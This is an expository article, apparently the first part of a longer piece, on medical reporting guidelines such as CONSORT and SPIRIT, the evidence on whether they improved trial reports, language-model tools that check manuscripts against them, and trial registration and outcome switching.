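# Clinical and scientific reporting guidelines adapted for AI evaluation

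## What a reporting guideline is and how medicine came to have them

A reporting guideline lists the minimum information that a report of a given type of study must contain. Medical researchers and journal editors wrote the first influential ones in the 1990s, because published papers often left out facts that readers needed to judge the results. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first published in 1996. Several groups have since adapted the idea to AI, first for systems in clinical use and more recently for tests of the capabilities and dangers of general-purpose models.

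### An incomplete trial report

Suppose doctors test a new drug for rheumatoid arthritis on 200 patients. In their paper, they write that they "randomised" the patients to the drug or to a placebo, an inert pill, and that the patients on the drug ended up with less pain. They don't say how anyone decided which patient got which pill.

The study appears to be a randomised controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that assigns participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison group. Random allocation makes the comparison fair. Each patient has a known probability of being assigned to either group, and chance alone decides which, so age, severity of disease and everything else that affects pain should be roughly balanced between the groups, including factors nobody measured. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

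This works only if the doctor who enrols patients cannot tell which assignment comes next. Suppose the assignments are in envelopes thin enough to read against a lamp. A doctor who hopes the drug will succeed, and sees that the next patient will get it, can find a reason to put off a patient with severe disease and enrol her when a placebo assignment comes up. If this happens a few dozen times, perhaps without conscious intent, the drug group will be healthier from the start, and the doctors will report a benefit that the drug did not produce. Allocation concealment guards against this by keeping upcoming assignments from the people who enrol participants. For example, a central telephone or computer service can release each assignment only once the patient is in the trial.

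Blinding, unlike allocation concealment, begins after assignment. It means keeping patients, carers or the people who measure outcomes from knowing who received what. A patient who knows that she is on the new drug may rate her pain lower for that reason alone. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators can always conceal allocation but cannot always blind, as in a trial comparing the pain of drawing blood from the ear with that of drawing it from the thumb.

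The arthritis doctors will also have measured pain at four weeks and at twelve, joint swelling, and days off work. With enough measurements, one may well favour the drug by chance. Investigators are therefore supposed to choose a primary outcome, the one measurement named in advance as the test of the study's main question, and to record it in the protocol, the full plan written before the study starts. Without the protocol, a reader cannot tell whether pain at twelve weeks was chosen in advance or picked afterwards because it gave the best result.

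Omissions like the one in this example were common and still are. In older surveys that Hopewell and colleagues collected, the method of allocating treatments was missing from 89% of reports of rheumatoid arthritis trials and from 44% of trial reports in general medical journals. Two newer studies found too little information to judge allocation concealment in 78% and 85% of trials. This matters because trials with inadequate or unclear concealment yield larger estimates of treatment effects than trials reported to have adequate concealment. But researchers who checked the protocols of some trials with no reported concealment found that the investigators may well have done everything properly. Although the omission is not itself evidence of cheating or carelessness in any particular trial, it leaves readers unable to tell the sound trials from the biased ones.

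### From SORT to the EQUATOR Network

Complaints about the quality of medical research go back at least to the 1910s. *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (Altman and Simera, 2015) describes a 1929 survey in which the physician Halbert Dunn checked 200 papers and concluded that about half should not have been published as they stood. Concern about the completeness of reports came much later, with the rise of systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question and assess them together. Reviewers cannot assess methods that a report doesn't describe. In 1982 a group of statisticians and physicians proposed that editors give authors a list of items to report. A few such lists appeared around 1990 but had very little effect.

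In 1993 a group of researchers and editors met in Ottawa to design a scale for scoring the quality of trials. Early in the meeting Tom Chalmers, a pioneer of randomised trials, argued that poor reporting undermined any attempt to assess published papers, and the group decided to work on reporting instead. It became the Standards of Reporting Trials (SORT) Group and published its recommendations as *A proposal for structured reporting of randomized controlled trials* (1994). In the same month the Asilomar Working Group separately published a checklist that overlapped with SORT's recommendations but differed in emphasis. Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the journal *JAMA*, suggested combining them. Representatives of both groups met in Chicago, and Begg, Cho and colleagues published the joint result, the first CONSORT statement, in *Improving the quality of reporting of randomized controlled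 trials* (1996). It consisted of a checklist and a diagram of the flow of participants through the trial.

The statistician Doug Altman introduced CONSORT to British readers in an editorial, *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*. He argued that authors must give readers enough information to know how the trial was performed. Readers "should not have to infer what was probably done", he wrote, and the current version of CONSORT still opens with that line.

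The CONSORT group revised the checklist in 2001 and again in 2010. The 2001 revision came with a long companion paper, the "explanation and elaboration", which gives the reason for each item, an example of good reporting and evidence on how often papers report it inadequately. The 2010 revision added an item on changes to outcomes after a trial has begun and another on registration, which means putting the main points of a plan in a public, time-stamped record before seeing the data. Researchers also wrote extensions, which add items to an existing guideline for a particular kind of study. One of the earliest covers trials that randomise whole groups of people, such as the patients of a clinic, and CONSORT-AI covers trials of AI systems.

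By the mid-2000s guidelines existed for several kinds of study, but too few authors followed them. In 2006 Altman obtained a one-year grant from Britain's National Health Service to promote their use, and the project grew into the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research), which launched in June 2008. EQUATOR trains authors and editors and keeps a free online register of guidelines. In September 2015 the register held 282 guidelines. About ten were core guidelines for a broad type of study, and most of the rest covered particular clinical areas or aspects of research. At that time EQUATOR listed guidelines regardless of how they were developed, so being listed did not indicate quality.

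### How experts write a guideline

*Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual method in 18 steps, drawn from the team's own work on more than ten guidelines. A small executive group first searches the literature for existing guidance, studies of what authors tend to leave out, and evidence on what biases the type of study the guideline will cover. The group then drafts candidate items, and a panel of experts rates them anonymously over several rounds to reach agreement, a procedure called a Delphi process. For CONSORT's extension on abstracts, the developers invited 109 people to rate 27 items in three rounds.

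At most about 30 people then meet to debate what to keep. A writing group turns their decisions into a checklist and, ideally, pilots it. One group developing a guideline for meta-analyses, for instance, tried its draft on two sets of students and revised it in response to their comments. The explanatory paper comes last and takes the longest. Moher and colleagues' cost estimates add up to about 120,000 Canadian dollars, most of it for the meeting.

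The original CONSORT group had strong evidence for including allocation concealment, because an empirical study had linked poor concealment to bias. Moher and colleagues concede that few items have such evidence behind them. More often, experts agree that readers need a piece of information, and perhaps have evidence that authors often omit it. A Delphi process measures agreement within a panel, so it matters who sits on the panel. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *CONSORT 2025 statement* that 317 people took part in the first Delphi round for the latest revision, including 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists and 17 patient representatives.

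Some researchers wanted the 2025 version to cover estimands, which are exact definitions of the treatment effect a trial sets out to measure, including how the analysis handles patients who stop or switch treatment. The proposal did not reach consensus, and estimands appear only in an optional box in the explanatory paper.

### CONSORT 2025 and SPIRIT 2025

Five leading medical journals published CONSORT 2025 simultaneously. Its 30 items, many with sub-items, run from the title to the limitations, and it keeps the flow diagram. Under seven new items, authors must state where others can obtain the anonymised data and statistical code, what conflicts of interest they have, whether patients or the public helped to plan the trial, which sites and practitioners were eligible to deliver the treatment, and how they looked for harms. They must also define who is included in each analysis and how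 they handled missing data, and describe the treatment as participants actually received it. A new open-science section brings together registration, access to the protocol and statistical analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest.

CONSORT covers the report at the end of a trial. Its companion, SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), first appeared in 2013 and covers the protocol written at the start. Its developers had found that many protocols did not adequately describe the primary outcome, the method of allocation or the planned analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has 34 items and a diagram of the schedule of enrolment, treatment and assessments. Some items, such as plans for obtaining consent and for compensating people whom the trial harms, have no counterpart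 in a finished report. Where the two checklists overlap, their wording now matches closely, because the two executive groups merged in 2020 and revised them together. A reader can therefore compare the protocol with the published paper item by item.

### Three items and the errors they expose

**Item 18, allocation concealment.** Authors must describe the mechanism used to implement the random sequence, such as a central computer or telephone service or a series of numbered, opaque, sealed containers, and any steps taken to hide the sequence until assignment. This information, which is missing from the arthritis paper, helps a reader detect selection bias, the steering of particular patients into particular groups. Hopewell and colleagues quote a detailed example from a team that lined its envelopes with aluminium foil against bright light, wrote each patient's name on the sealed envelope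 so that carbon paper copied it onto the card inside, and filmed the process. A second researcher later watched the tapes to check that the envelopes were still sealed when the names were written. If the report had said only "we used envelopes", a reader could not have distinguished this trial from the one with the lamp.

**Item 10, changes to the trial.** Authors must report every important change they made after the trial began, including any outcome or analysis that they had not specified in advance, and give the reason. The error at stake is outcome switching: reporting different outcomes from those named in advance without saying so. It is easy to do, because a single scale can supply many outcomes. A depression score can appear as an average or as the proportion of patients whose score fell by half, and at two, four, six or eight weeks, which already makes eight candidates. (Item 14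 therefore requires authors to pin down the measure, the form of the data, the summary statistic and the time point for each outcome.)

Changing an outcome is sometimes justified. In one trial the primary outcome was death from any cause, but too few patients were dying for the planned number of participants to settle the question. The steering committee added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease. The investigators disclosed the change and explained that it followed an analysis with the treatment groups masked. The masking matters most because a committee cannot pick the outcome that favors the drug without seeing which group is doing better.

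**Item 22, participant flow,** requires a trial report to give, for each group, the number of people randomly assigned, the number who received the intended treatment and the number included in the analysis of the primary outcome. It must also give all losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons. For example, suppose 100 people take a useless drug and 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group improve. Of the people who did not improve on the drug, 20 stop taking it because of side effects, and the investigators drop them from the analysis. The drug's success rate becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, against 50% for the placebo. The percentages alone suggest that the drug works. If the report gives the counts, a reader can see that 20 people are missing from the drug group and none from the placebo group, and can add them back. The principle of keeping everyone in the analysis, in the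 group to which they were randomly assigned, is called intention to treat.

The flow diagram shows these counts from enrolment to analysis. It is CONSORT's most widely adopted recommendation, according to Altman and Simera, although published diagrams often lack some of the required numbers.

### Reporting, conduct and risk of bias

None of these items requires investigators to run a trial well. Investigators who assign patients by date of birth, a predictable method that invites bias, can comply fully with CONSORT by describing the method and not calling it random, but their trial is still poor. A sound method can also go unreported, as in the trials whose protocols describe proper concealment that the published papers omit. Completeness of reporting, the share of required items that a published report contains, is therefore separate from risk of bias, the likelihood that a study's design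 or analysis pushed its result away from the truth.

Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT as a quality score for this reason. Reviewers can judge risk of bias with other instruments, notably one from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, but they need the facts in a complete report to apply it. Many older quality scales combined how well a trial was done with how well it was reported, so a low score might mean a bad trial or only a badly written paper.

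Reporting guidelines may still improve research indirectly, because an investigator who knows she will have to describe her method of concealment has a reason to choose a good one. Moher and colleagues reported in 2010 that belief in this effect was growing, but they called the evidence anecdotal.

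## Whether the CONSORT checklist made trial reports more complete

Reports of randomised trials are more complete than they were before CONSORT, but many still omit facts readers need. It is hard to know how much of the improvement CONSORT caused, because journals were not randomly assigned to adopt it. Researchers have compared journals that endorse the checklist with journals that don't, and have run randomised trials of particular ways to get authors to follow it.

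*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of how trial reporting has changed over time. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to assess 21,041 open-access trial reports, one checklist item at a time. The share of items reported rose from 27% in papers from before 1990 to 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 onwards. Only 16% of all the papers described how the investigators concealed allocation. The rise coincides with CONSORT and its revisions, but medical journals changed in other ways over those decades, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the checklist.

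### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials for their Cochrane review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. They counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had backed the checklist in an editorial, recommended or required it in its instructions to authors, or asked authors to submit a completed copy. They compared endorsing with non-endorsing journals on 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four kinds of blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of these, and five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level: allocation concealment, the method of generating the random sequence, the reasoning behind the sample size, the scientific background and the total score.

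The share of trials that adequately described allocation concealment was 1.81 times as high in journals that endorsed CONSORT as in other journals. If the share in other journals was 20%, this relative risk implies about 36% in endorsing journals, where nearly two-thirds of trials would still lack an adequate description. If it was 50%, the ratio implies about 90%. The figure measures how often trials reported concealment adequately, not how well they carried it out. The 99% confidence interval is wide, from 1.25 to 2.61, and the 16 evaluations behind the average differed a good deal.

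The ratio also does not show that endorsement caused the difference, because none of the evaluations was a randomised experiment. A journal that endorses CONSORT may also have more staff, stricter reviewers and better-funded trials to choose from, any of which could produce fuller reports. Eleven evaluations compared the same journals before and after endorsement, which removes fixed differences between journals, but reports were probably improving over time anyway. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. To be conservative, they used 99% intervals instead of the usual 95%, but a wider interval only protects against chance. If better journals are more likely to endorse CONSORT, every evaluation will be biased in the same direction, and pooling them will not remove the bias.

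Three of the review's five authors (Altman, Schulz and Moher) had led CONSORT from the start, and a fourth worked on its staff. They disclosed this and drew a modest conclusion, that endorsement by journals may improve reporting but that reporting remained inadequate even in journals that endorsed the checklist.

### Tools for authors and reminders for reviewers

When researchers can't randomise journals, they can randomise authors or manuscripts. In an early trial, students drafted sections of a paper from a published protocol, and a writing tool based on CONSORT made their drafts more complete. A related tool given to authors at 46 journals after they submitted their papers had no detectable effect.

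One explanation was that help after submission comes too late. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, therefore recruited 130 authors who were just starting to write up a study. Half received a Word template containing the items of the relevant guideline, and half received only a recommendation to use that guideline. Authors returned 37 manuscripts. Those written with the template reported 57% of items completely, compared with 50% for the others, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 5 percentage points worse to 18 points better. There were too few manuscripts to determine whether the template was useless or quite helpful.

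The evidence on peer reviewers is much firmer. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials that randomised submitted manuscripts. For half the manuscripts, the journal sent reviewers an extra email that listed ten important and often neglected items, explained each briefly, and told the reviewers to ask authors for anything missing. The other manuscripts went through the journal's usual review. Assessors who did not know each paper's group then checked the published versions.

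The first trial covered reports of trial results at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. Authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items in the reminder group and 66.6% in the control group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0). The second trial covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open* and used items from SPIRIT. The corresponding figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). When planning the trials, the researchers set the smallest worthwhile effect at one extra item out of ten, or 10 points. Both intervals lie below that, so the trials were large enough to give informative negative results.

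### Where the reminder lost its effect

In *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) examined the reviewers' comments on 533 of these manuscripts, 265 with the reminder and 268 without. They counted how many of the ten items reviewers had asked authors to clarify, and followed those requests through to publication.

| | Reminder | No reminder |
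|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers asked authors to clarify | 560 | 352 |
| Of these, items in manuscripts that journals later published | 308 | 197 |
| Of these, items that authors reported adequately in the published article | 173 | 105 |

The reminder did lead reviewers to ask about more of the items, 21.1% with it and 13.1% without it, a difference of 8.0 percentage points. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that the difference shrank to 4.2 points when they counted only requests on published manuscripts, and to 2.6 points when they counted only those that authors had satisfied. They attribute the decrease to rejected manuscripts and to authors who did not make the changes.

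The first part of that explanation is weaker than it looks, because the drop from 8.0 to 4.2 points comes from removing the requests on unpublished manuscripts while still dividing by the items in all the manuscripts. Among published manuscripts alone, reviewers asked about 20.5% of items with the reminder and 13.0% without it, nearly the same gap as before. Rejection explains why much of the reviewers' extra work was wasted, but it can't explain why the published articles were hardly better, since the original trials compared only published articles.

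A better explanation is that authors adequately reported only about 55% of the items that reviewers had questioned, with or without the reminder. Reviewers also overlooked many items. In the protocol trial, reviewers who had the list questioned 21% of the items, yet more than half of the items in that group were still inadequately reported at publication. Speich and colleagues suggest that busy, unpaid reviewers may not welcome another task, and that they often know the guidelines no better than the authors do.

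### An expert who sends specific requests

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested a more demanding approach at *BMJ Open*. They randomised 24 manuscripts, 12 to ordinary peer review and 12 to ordinary review plus a check by a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well. He looked for eight items that matter for judging risk of bias, such as allocation concealment, blinding and losses of participants. For each gap, he wrote a precise request with an example of good reporting. If a paper said only that a trial was "double-blind", he asked the authors to state who was blinded. The journal's editor included his report with the reviewers' comments in the decision letter.

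After revision, manuscripts in the expert's group reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items adequately, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjustment for how complete the manuscripts were at the start. Authors revised nine manuscripts in each group. Six of the nine that the expert had checked reached the full score, compared with one control manuscript, which already had a full score before revision.

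The trial was small, and the result depends somewhat on the six manuscripts that editors rejected, three in each group. These never came back in revised form, so the researchers gave each one a score of eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal. This rule is odd because it gives the worst manuscripts the best scores, but there is still a difference of 1.75 items between the groups when the rejected manuscripts are excluded. The difference disappears only if one assumes that the three in the expert's group would not have improved at all and the three in the control group would have become perfect, which is unlikely because the control manuscripts barely improved.

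Other evidence gives this result only limited support. Speich and colleagues write that two randomised trials of expert checking, this one and one from 2011, showed strong improvement. In the 2011 trial, a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Blanco and colleagues describe its benefit as only slight, and smaller than its investigators had expected. Together, these accounts plausibly suggest that expert checking works but that the size of its effect is uncertain.

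It is also slow. The student took 87 minutes per manuscript on average to check eight items, and the current CONSORT has 30.

### Software that checks manuscripts

A language model can check a paper in a minute or so for a few cents, and several groups have measured how well it does, with results that depend heavily on the measure. In Kataoka, So and colleagues' *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), ten models checked systematic reviews against PRISMA, the equivalent of CONSORT for such reviews, and agreed with human raters on 71% to 83% of items. One of them, Qwen3-Max, then checked a larger set of 120 reviews and recognised 95% of the items that authors had reported but only 49% of those they had left out. An editor needs the second figure, because the check is meant to find what is missing. Some models had the opposite tendency. GPT-5, for example,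 caught 86% of the missing items but wrongly flagged 23% of the reported ones.

Part of the difficulty is that a single checklist item often covers several facts. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) split the items of CONSORT and SPIRIT into 119 narrower questions and answered them by hand for 200 articles. They then built a system in which a small trained model picks out the relevant sentences and GPT-5 uses them to answer each question. The system scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The score was 0.89 when experts picked the sentences. It fell to 0.48 when GPT-5 received the whole article, although this test covered only ten questions on five pairs of articles. Overall, the system agreed with the human answers about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other. On the six test articles that allowed a direct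 comparison, however, the humans agreed more closely (0.84 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Different models can also give the same paper very different scores. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models' assessments of 20 immunology trials, using identical instructions. The average compliance score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five papers would have met a 90% threshold under ChatGPT-4o's scores, and none under the other two models' scores. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper gave its background and objectives, and disagreed most about items such as losses after randomisation. No human scored the same papers, so the study cannot show which model was right.

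CONSORT-AI adds items for trials of AI systems, such as the version of the algorithm and the handling of poor-quality input data. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), the best of six models from early 2024 matched published human ratings on 86.5% of these items and the worst on 61.9%. Humans also have trouble with these judgements, as the researchers' own ratings of the same 41 trials agreed only moderately with the published ones. *RAPID*, a tool that generates completed checklists, reached 92% accuracy on a set of CONSORT items and 84% on CONSORT-AI items.

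Developers have since released stronger models than most of the ones these studies tested, and some of the errors will probably disappear. Journals would still have to decide how much detail counts as adequate. None of these studies tested whether an automated check makes published papers more complete. The experience with reviewers is a reason for caution, because a correct list of gaps helps little if authors can ignore it.

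### Endorsement and enforcement

A journal endorses a guideline when it tells authors to use it, and enforces it when someone checks the manuscript against the checklist and delays publication until the authors fill the gaps. Many journals stop well short of enforcement. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* covers 43 journals, only six of which required authors to follow CONSORT. *BMJ Open* required trial authors to submit a completed checklist, but Blanco and colleagues noticed that its editors sometimes sent manuscripts to reviewers without one.

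The Cochrane review could not separate journals that checked compliance with CONSORT from those that only endorsed it, because too few journals published their editorial procedures. Its average therefore mixes the two and may understate what a journal could achieve by checking. Leaders of CONSORT and SPIRIT, including Moher and Boutron, now call for active enforcement. Their commentary on the 2025 checklists, *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, criticizes journals that only "encourage" the use of guidelines, and adds that funders and universities do not appear to require them either.

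In experiments, a general reminder to reviewers did not produce a worthwhile improvement in reporting, but specific requests from someone who had checked the manuscript did, in one small trial. The checker could not reject a paper, but his requests arrived in a letter from the editor, who could, and this may be part of why authors complied. No trial has compared the same check with and without the threat of rejection, so the importance of that threat is inferred mainly from how often authors did not meet ordinary reviewers' requests. Ramirez and colleagues recommend that journal staff make sure authors deal with such requests before publication. The journal *Trials* already employs expert reviewers to check adherence, but most journals would struggle to pay for them.

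## Trial registries and switched outcomes

A trial report can look complete and still mislead, because readers can't see what it leaves out. Suppose the arthritis doctors measured twenty things and the drug does nothing. At the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one of the twenty to show a difference by chance. If they carefully write up only that one, with its confidence interval and a flow diagram, readers who don't know about the other nineteen will see nothing wrong with the paper.

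Authors can make the same kind of choice within a single outcome. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 if they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Depending on the definition, the trial could have supported a claim of a large effect or no claim at all. The reanalysis shows that the original investigators had a lot of freedom to choose a definition for its result, but it doesn't show that they did.

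Registering outcomes in advance takes away some of this room. It also leaves a trace of trials whose results never appear.

### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Publication bias is the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. Measuring it requires a list of all trials, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs, because companies must register a trial with the agency in advance if they intend to use it to win approval.

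*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* compares the FDA's records of 105 antidepressant trials with their journal publications. The FDA considered 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive because their authors omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones.

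The FDA judged 50% of all the trials positive, and 68% of the published ones (52 of 77). In the published articles, 81% were reported as positive (62 of 77). Missing trials therefore distorted the published record somewhat more than switched outcomes did. In an earlier analysis of 74 of these trials, led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner, the drugs' effects were 32% larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

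### How registration became a condition of publication

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Library of Medicine, and required registration of trials that test treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In practice, most trials were not registered. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group that included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, complained that registration was still largely voluntary.

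In *Clinical Trial Registration*, the ICMJE editors announced that their 11 journals would consider a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 for publication only if the investigators had registered it by the time enrolment began. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. This policy was stricter than CONSORT. *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) notes that the 2001 CONSORT checklist had called registration desirable but not essential.

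A registry entry is useful only if it is specific. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) adopted a list of 20 required fields, including the primary outcome and when it would be measured, such as "blood pressure at 12 months". They also complained that some drug companies were entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, and warned that they would treat such entries as inadequate.

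Congress went further in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act, which requires investigators to register most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest phase and to report the results, as He, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*. Investigators must also post the full protocols of many regulated trials, but only when they post the results, according to *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022*. Until then, the public plan may be only a short registry entry.

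### The COMPare project

A registry does not stop researchers from switching outcomes, so someone has to compare the plan with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's organisers listed all five journals as endorsing the checklist.

For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began, but only 29 trials had one. For the others, they used the registry entry as it was before the trial began, which they found in the entry's history. One researcher listed every planned outcome and searched the paper and its appendices for it, a second checked the list, and a senior academic then repeated the extraction. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

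The team checked how many planned outcomes each paper reported, whether the primary outcomes were still reported as primary, and how many new outcomes were added without saying they were new. If a paper disclosed a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason.

The investigators had planned 97 primary outcomes. Their papers reported 74 of these correctly, demoted four to secondary outcomes and left out 19. The papers included only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. In 58 trials (87%), the discrepancies broke CONSORT's rules, and the team wrote to the journal about each of these trials.

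A trial could count towards the 87% because of problems with secondary outcomes alone, so the figure is not a rate of bias. In the *New England Journal*, 27 of 28 primary outcomes were reported correctly, yet 20 of 22 trials needed a letter. The 13 trials (19%) that failed to report at least one planned primary outcome are probably more worrying. Goldacre and colleagues didn't test whether the changes made the treatments look better, but Prieto and colleagues cite an analysis of trials in high-impact journals in which 54 of 82 assessable discrepancies (66%) favoured statistically significant results.

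| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, in print |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, of which 2 also in print |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* accepted letters from readers for only two weeks and took an average of 150 days to publish them. Its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were misreported.

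Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They also said they had no space for every outcome, which is hard to accept because the journal's papers added an average of nearly three undeclared outcomes each. They suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that had taken trained researchers up to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors called the letters repetitive and vague. The team detailed every misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

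The longest dispute was with *Annals*, whose editors published an unsigned critique. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. The first objection is misplaced, since CONSORT allows changes that are disclosed. Their complaint that registry entries are often vague or out of date is more reasonable. Goldacre and colleagues themselves found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, spread over two registries and a protocol. But the editors said they relied on protocols instead, and none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol that predated the trial, so outsiders could not check.

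*The BMJ* formally corrected one paper. No other journal corrected the outcomes in any of the 58.

A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), analyses the replies from twenty teams of trial authors. Some authors argued that they had settled their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that they chose outcomes with favourable results, but it doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the paper.

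One weakness of COMPare is that its team judged a dispute it was part of, classifying the editors' objections as errors or rhetoric. However, the team posted its coding sheets for all 67 trials online, where editors and authors had good reason to look for mistakes. The team acknowledges two errors among 756 discrepancies.

Nearly a decade later, compliance was still patchy. Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 across all specialties. Investigators had registered 69 (53%) in advance, and 24 of those 69 papers gave a primary outcome that differed from the registered one. Only 37 of the 130 (28%) had both advance registration and a matching primary outcome. Of the trials without advance registration, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions explicitly required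 it.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

If investigators used to choose their outcomes after seeing the data, successes should have become rarer once they had to commit in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

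Registration may not explain the whole drop, because the registered trials were also the later ones, and anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot infer a cause. They rule out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed (60% and 64%). Two other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less benefit for a new drug to add, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

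The start dates raise a further doubt, because 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Their investigators can't have registered a primary outcome there at the outset, though they may well have fixed one in a protocol. And 8% is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the intervention on the primary outcome, so the institute's choice of treatments to test may also have contributed.

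Another result from the same study is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on a comparison over time. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented about half of these trials as successes. It is not known whether investigators in the earlier trials did this.

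### Trials of AI systems

He and colleagues looked for similar problems in medical AI. They found 3,710 registered trials of AI systems in ClinicalTrials.gov and its European counterpart. Investigators had completed 1,106 of these, but only 101 had results in a registry. The researchers could compare the posted results of 26 trials with 28 journal articles.

None of the 28 articles agreed completely with the registry. Fifteen reported fewer secondary outcomes than the investigators had posted there, and 15 reported fewer adverse events (harms to patients during the trial). Two articles reported fewer primary outcomes than the registry, and four reported more.

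COMPare compared results with the plan, whereas He and colleagues compared two accounts of the results, both written after the trial. They can therefore show that authors left things out of articles, but not that authors dropped outcomes they had originally promised. The sample is also tiny, and investigators who post results at all may be more careful than most. Registration may often have come late, since 181 articles on registered AI trials appeared within a year of the trial's start, and He and colleagues suspect that some of those authors registered only because a journal asked.

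Much medical AI research falls outside these rules. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that researchers who build a model to predict, say, which cancer patients will relapse have no general obligation to register the study. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which reviews tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, points out that researchers can therefore emphasise whichever metric or split of the data makes their model look best.

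### The best of ten benchmarks

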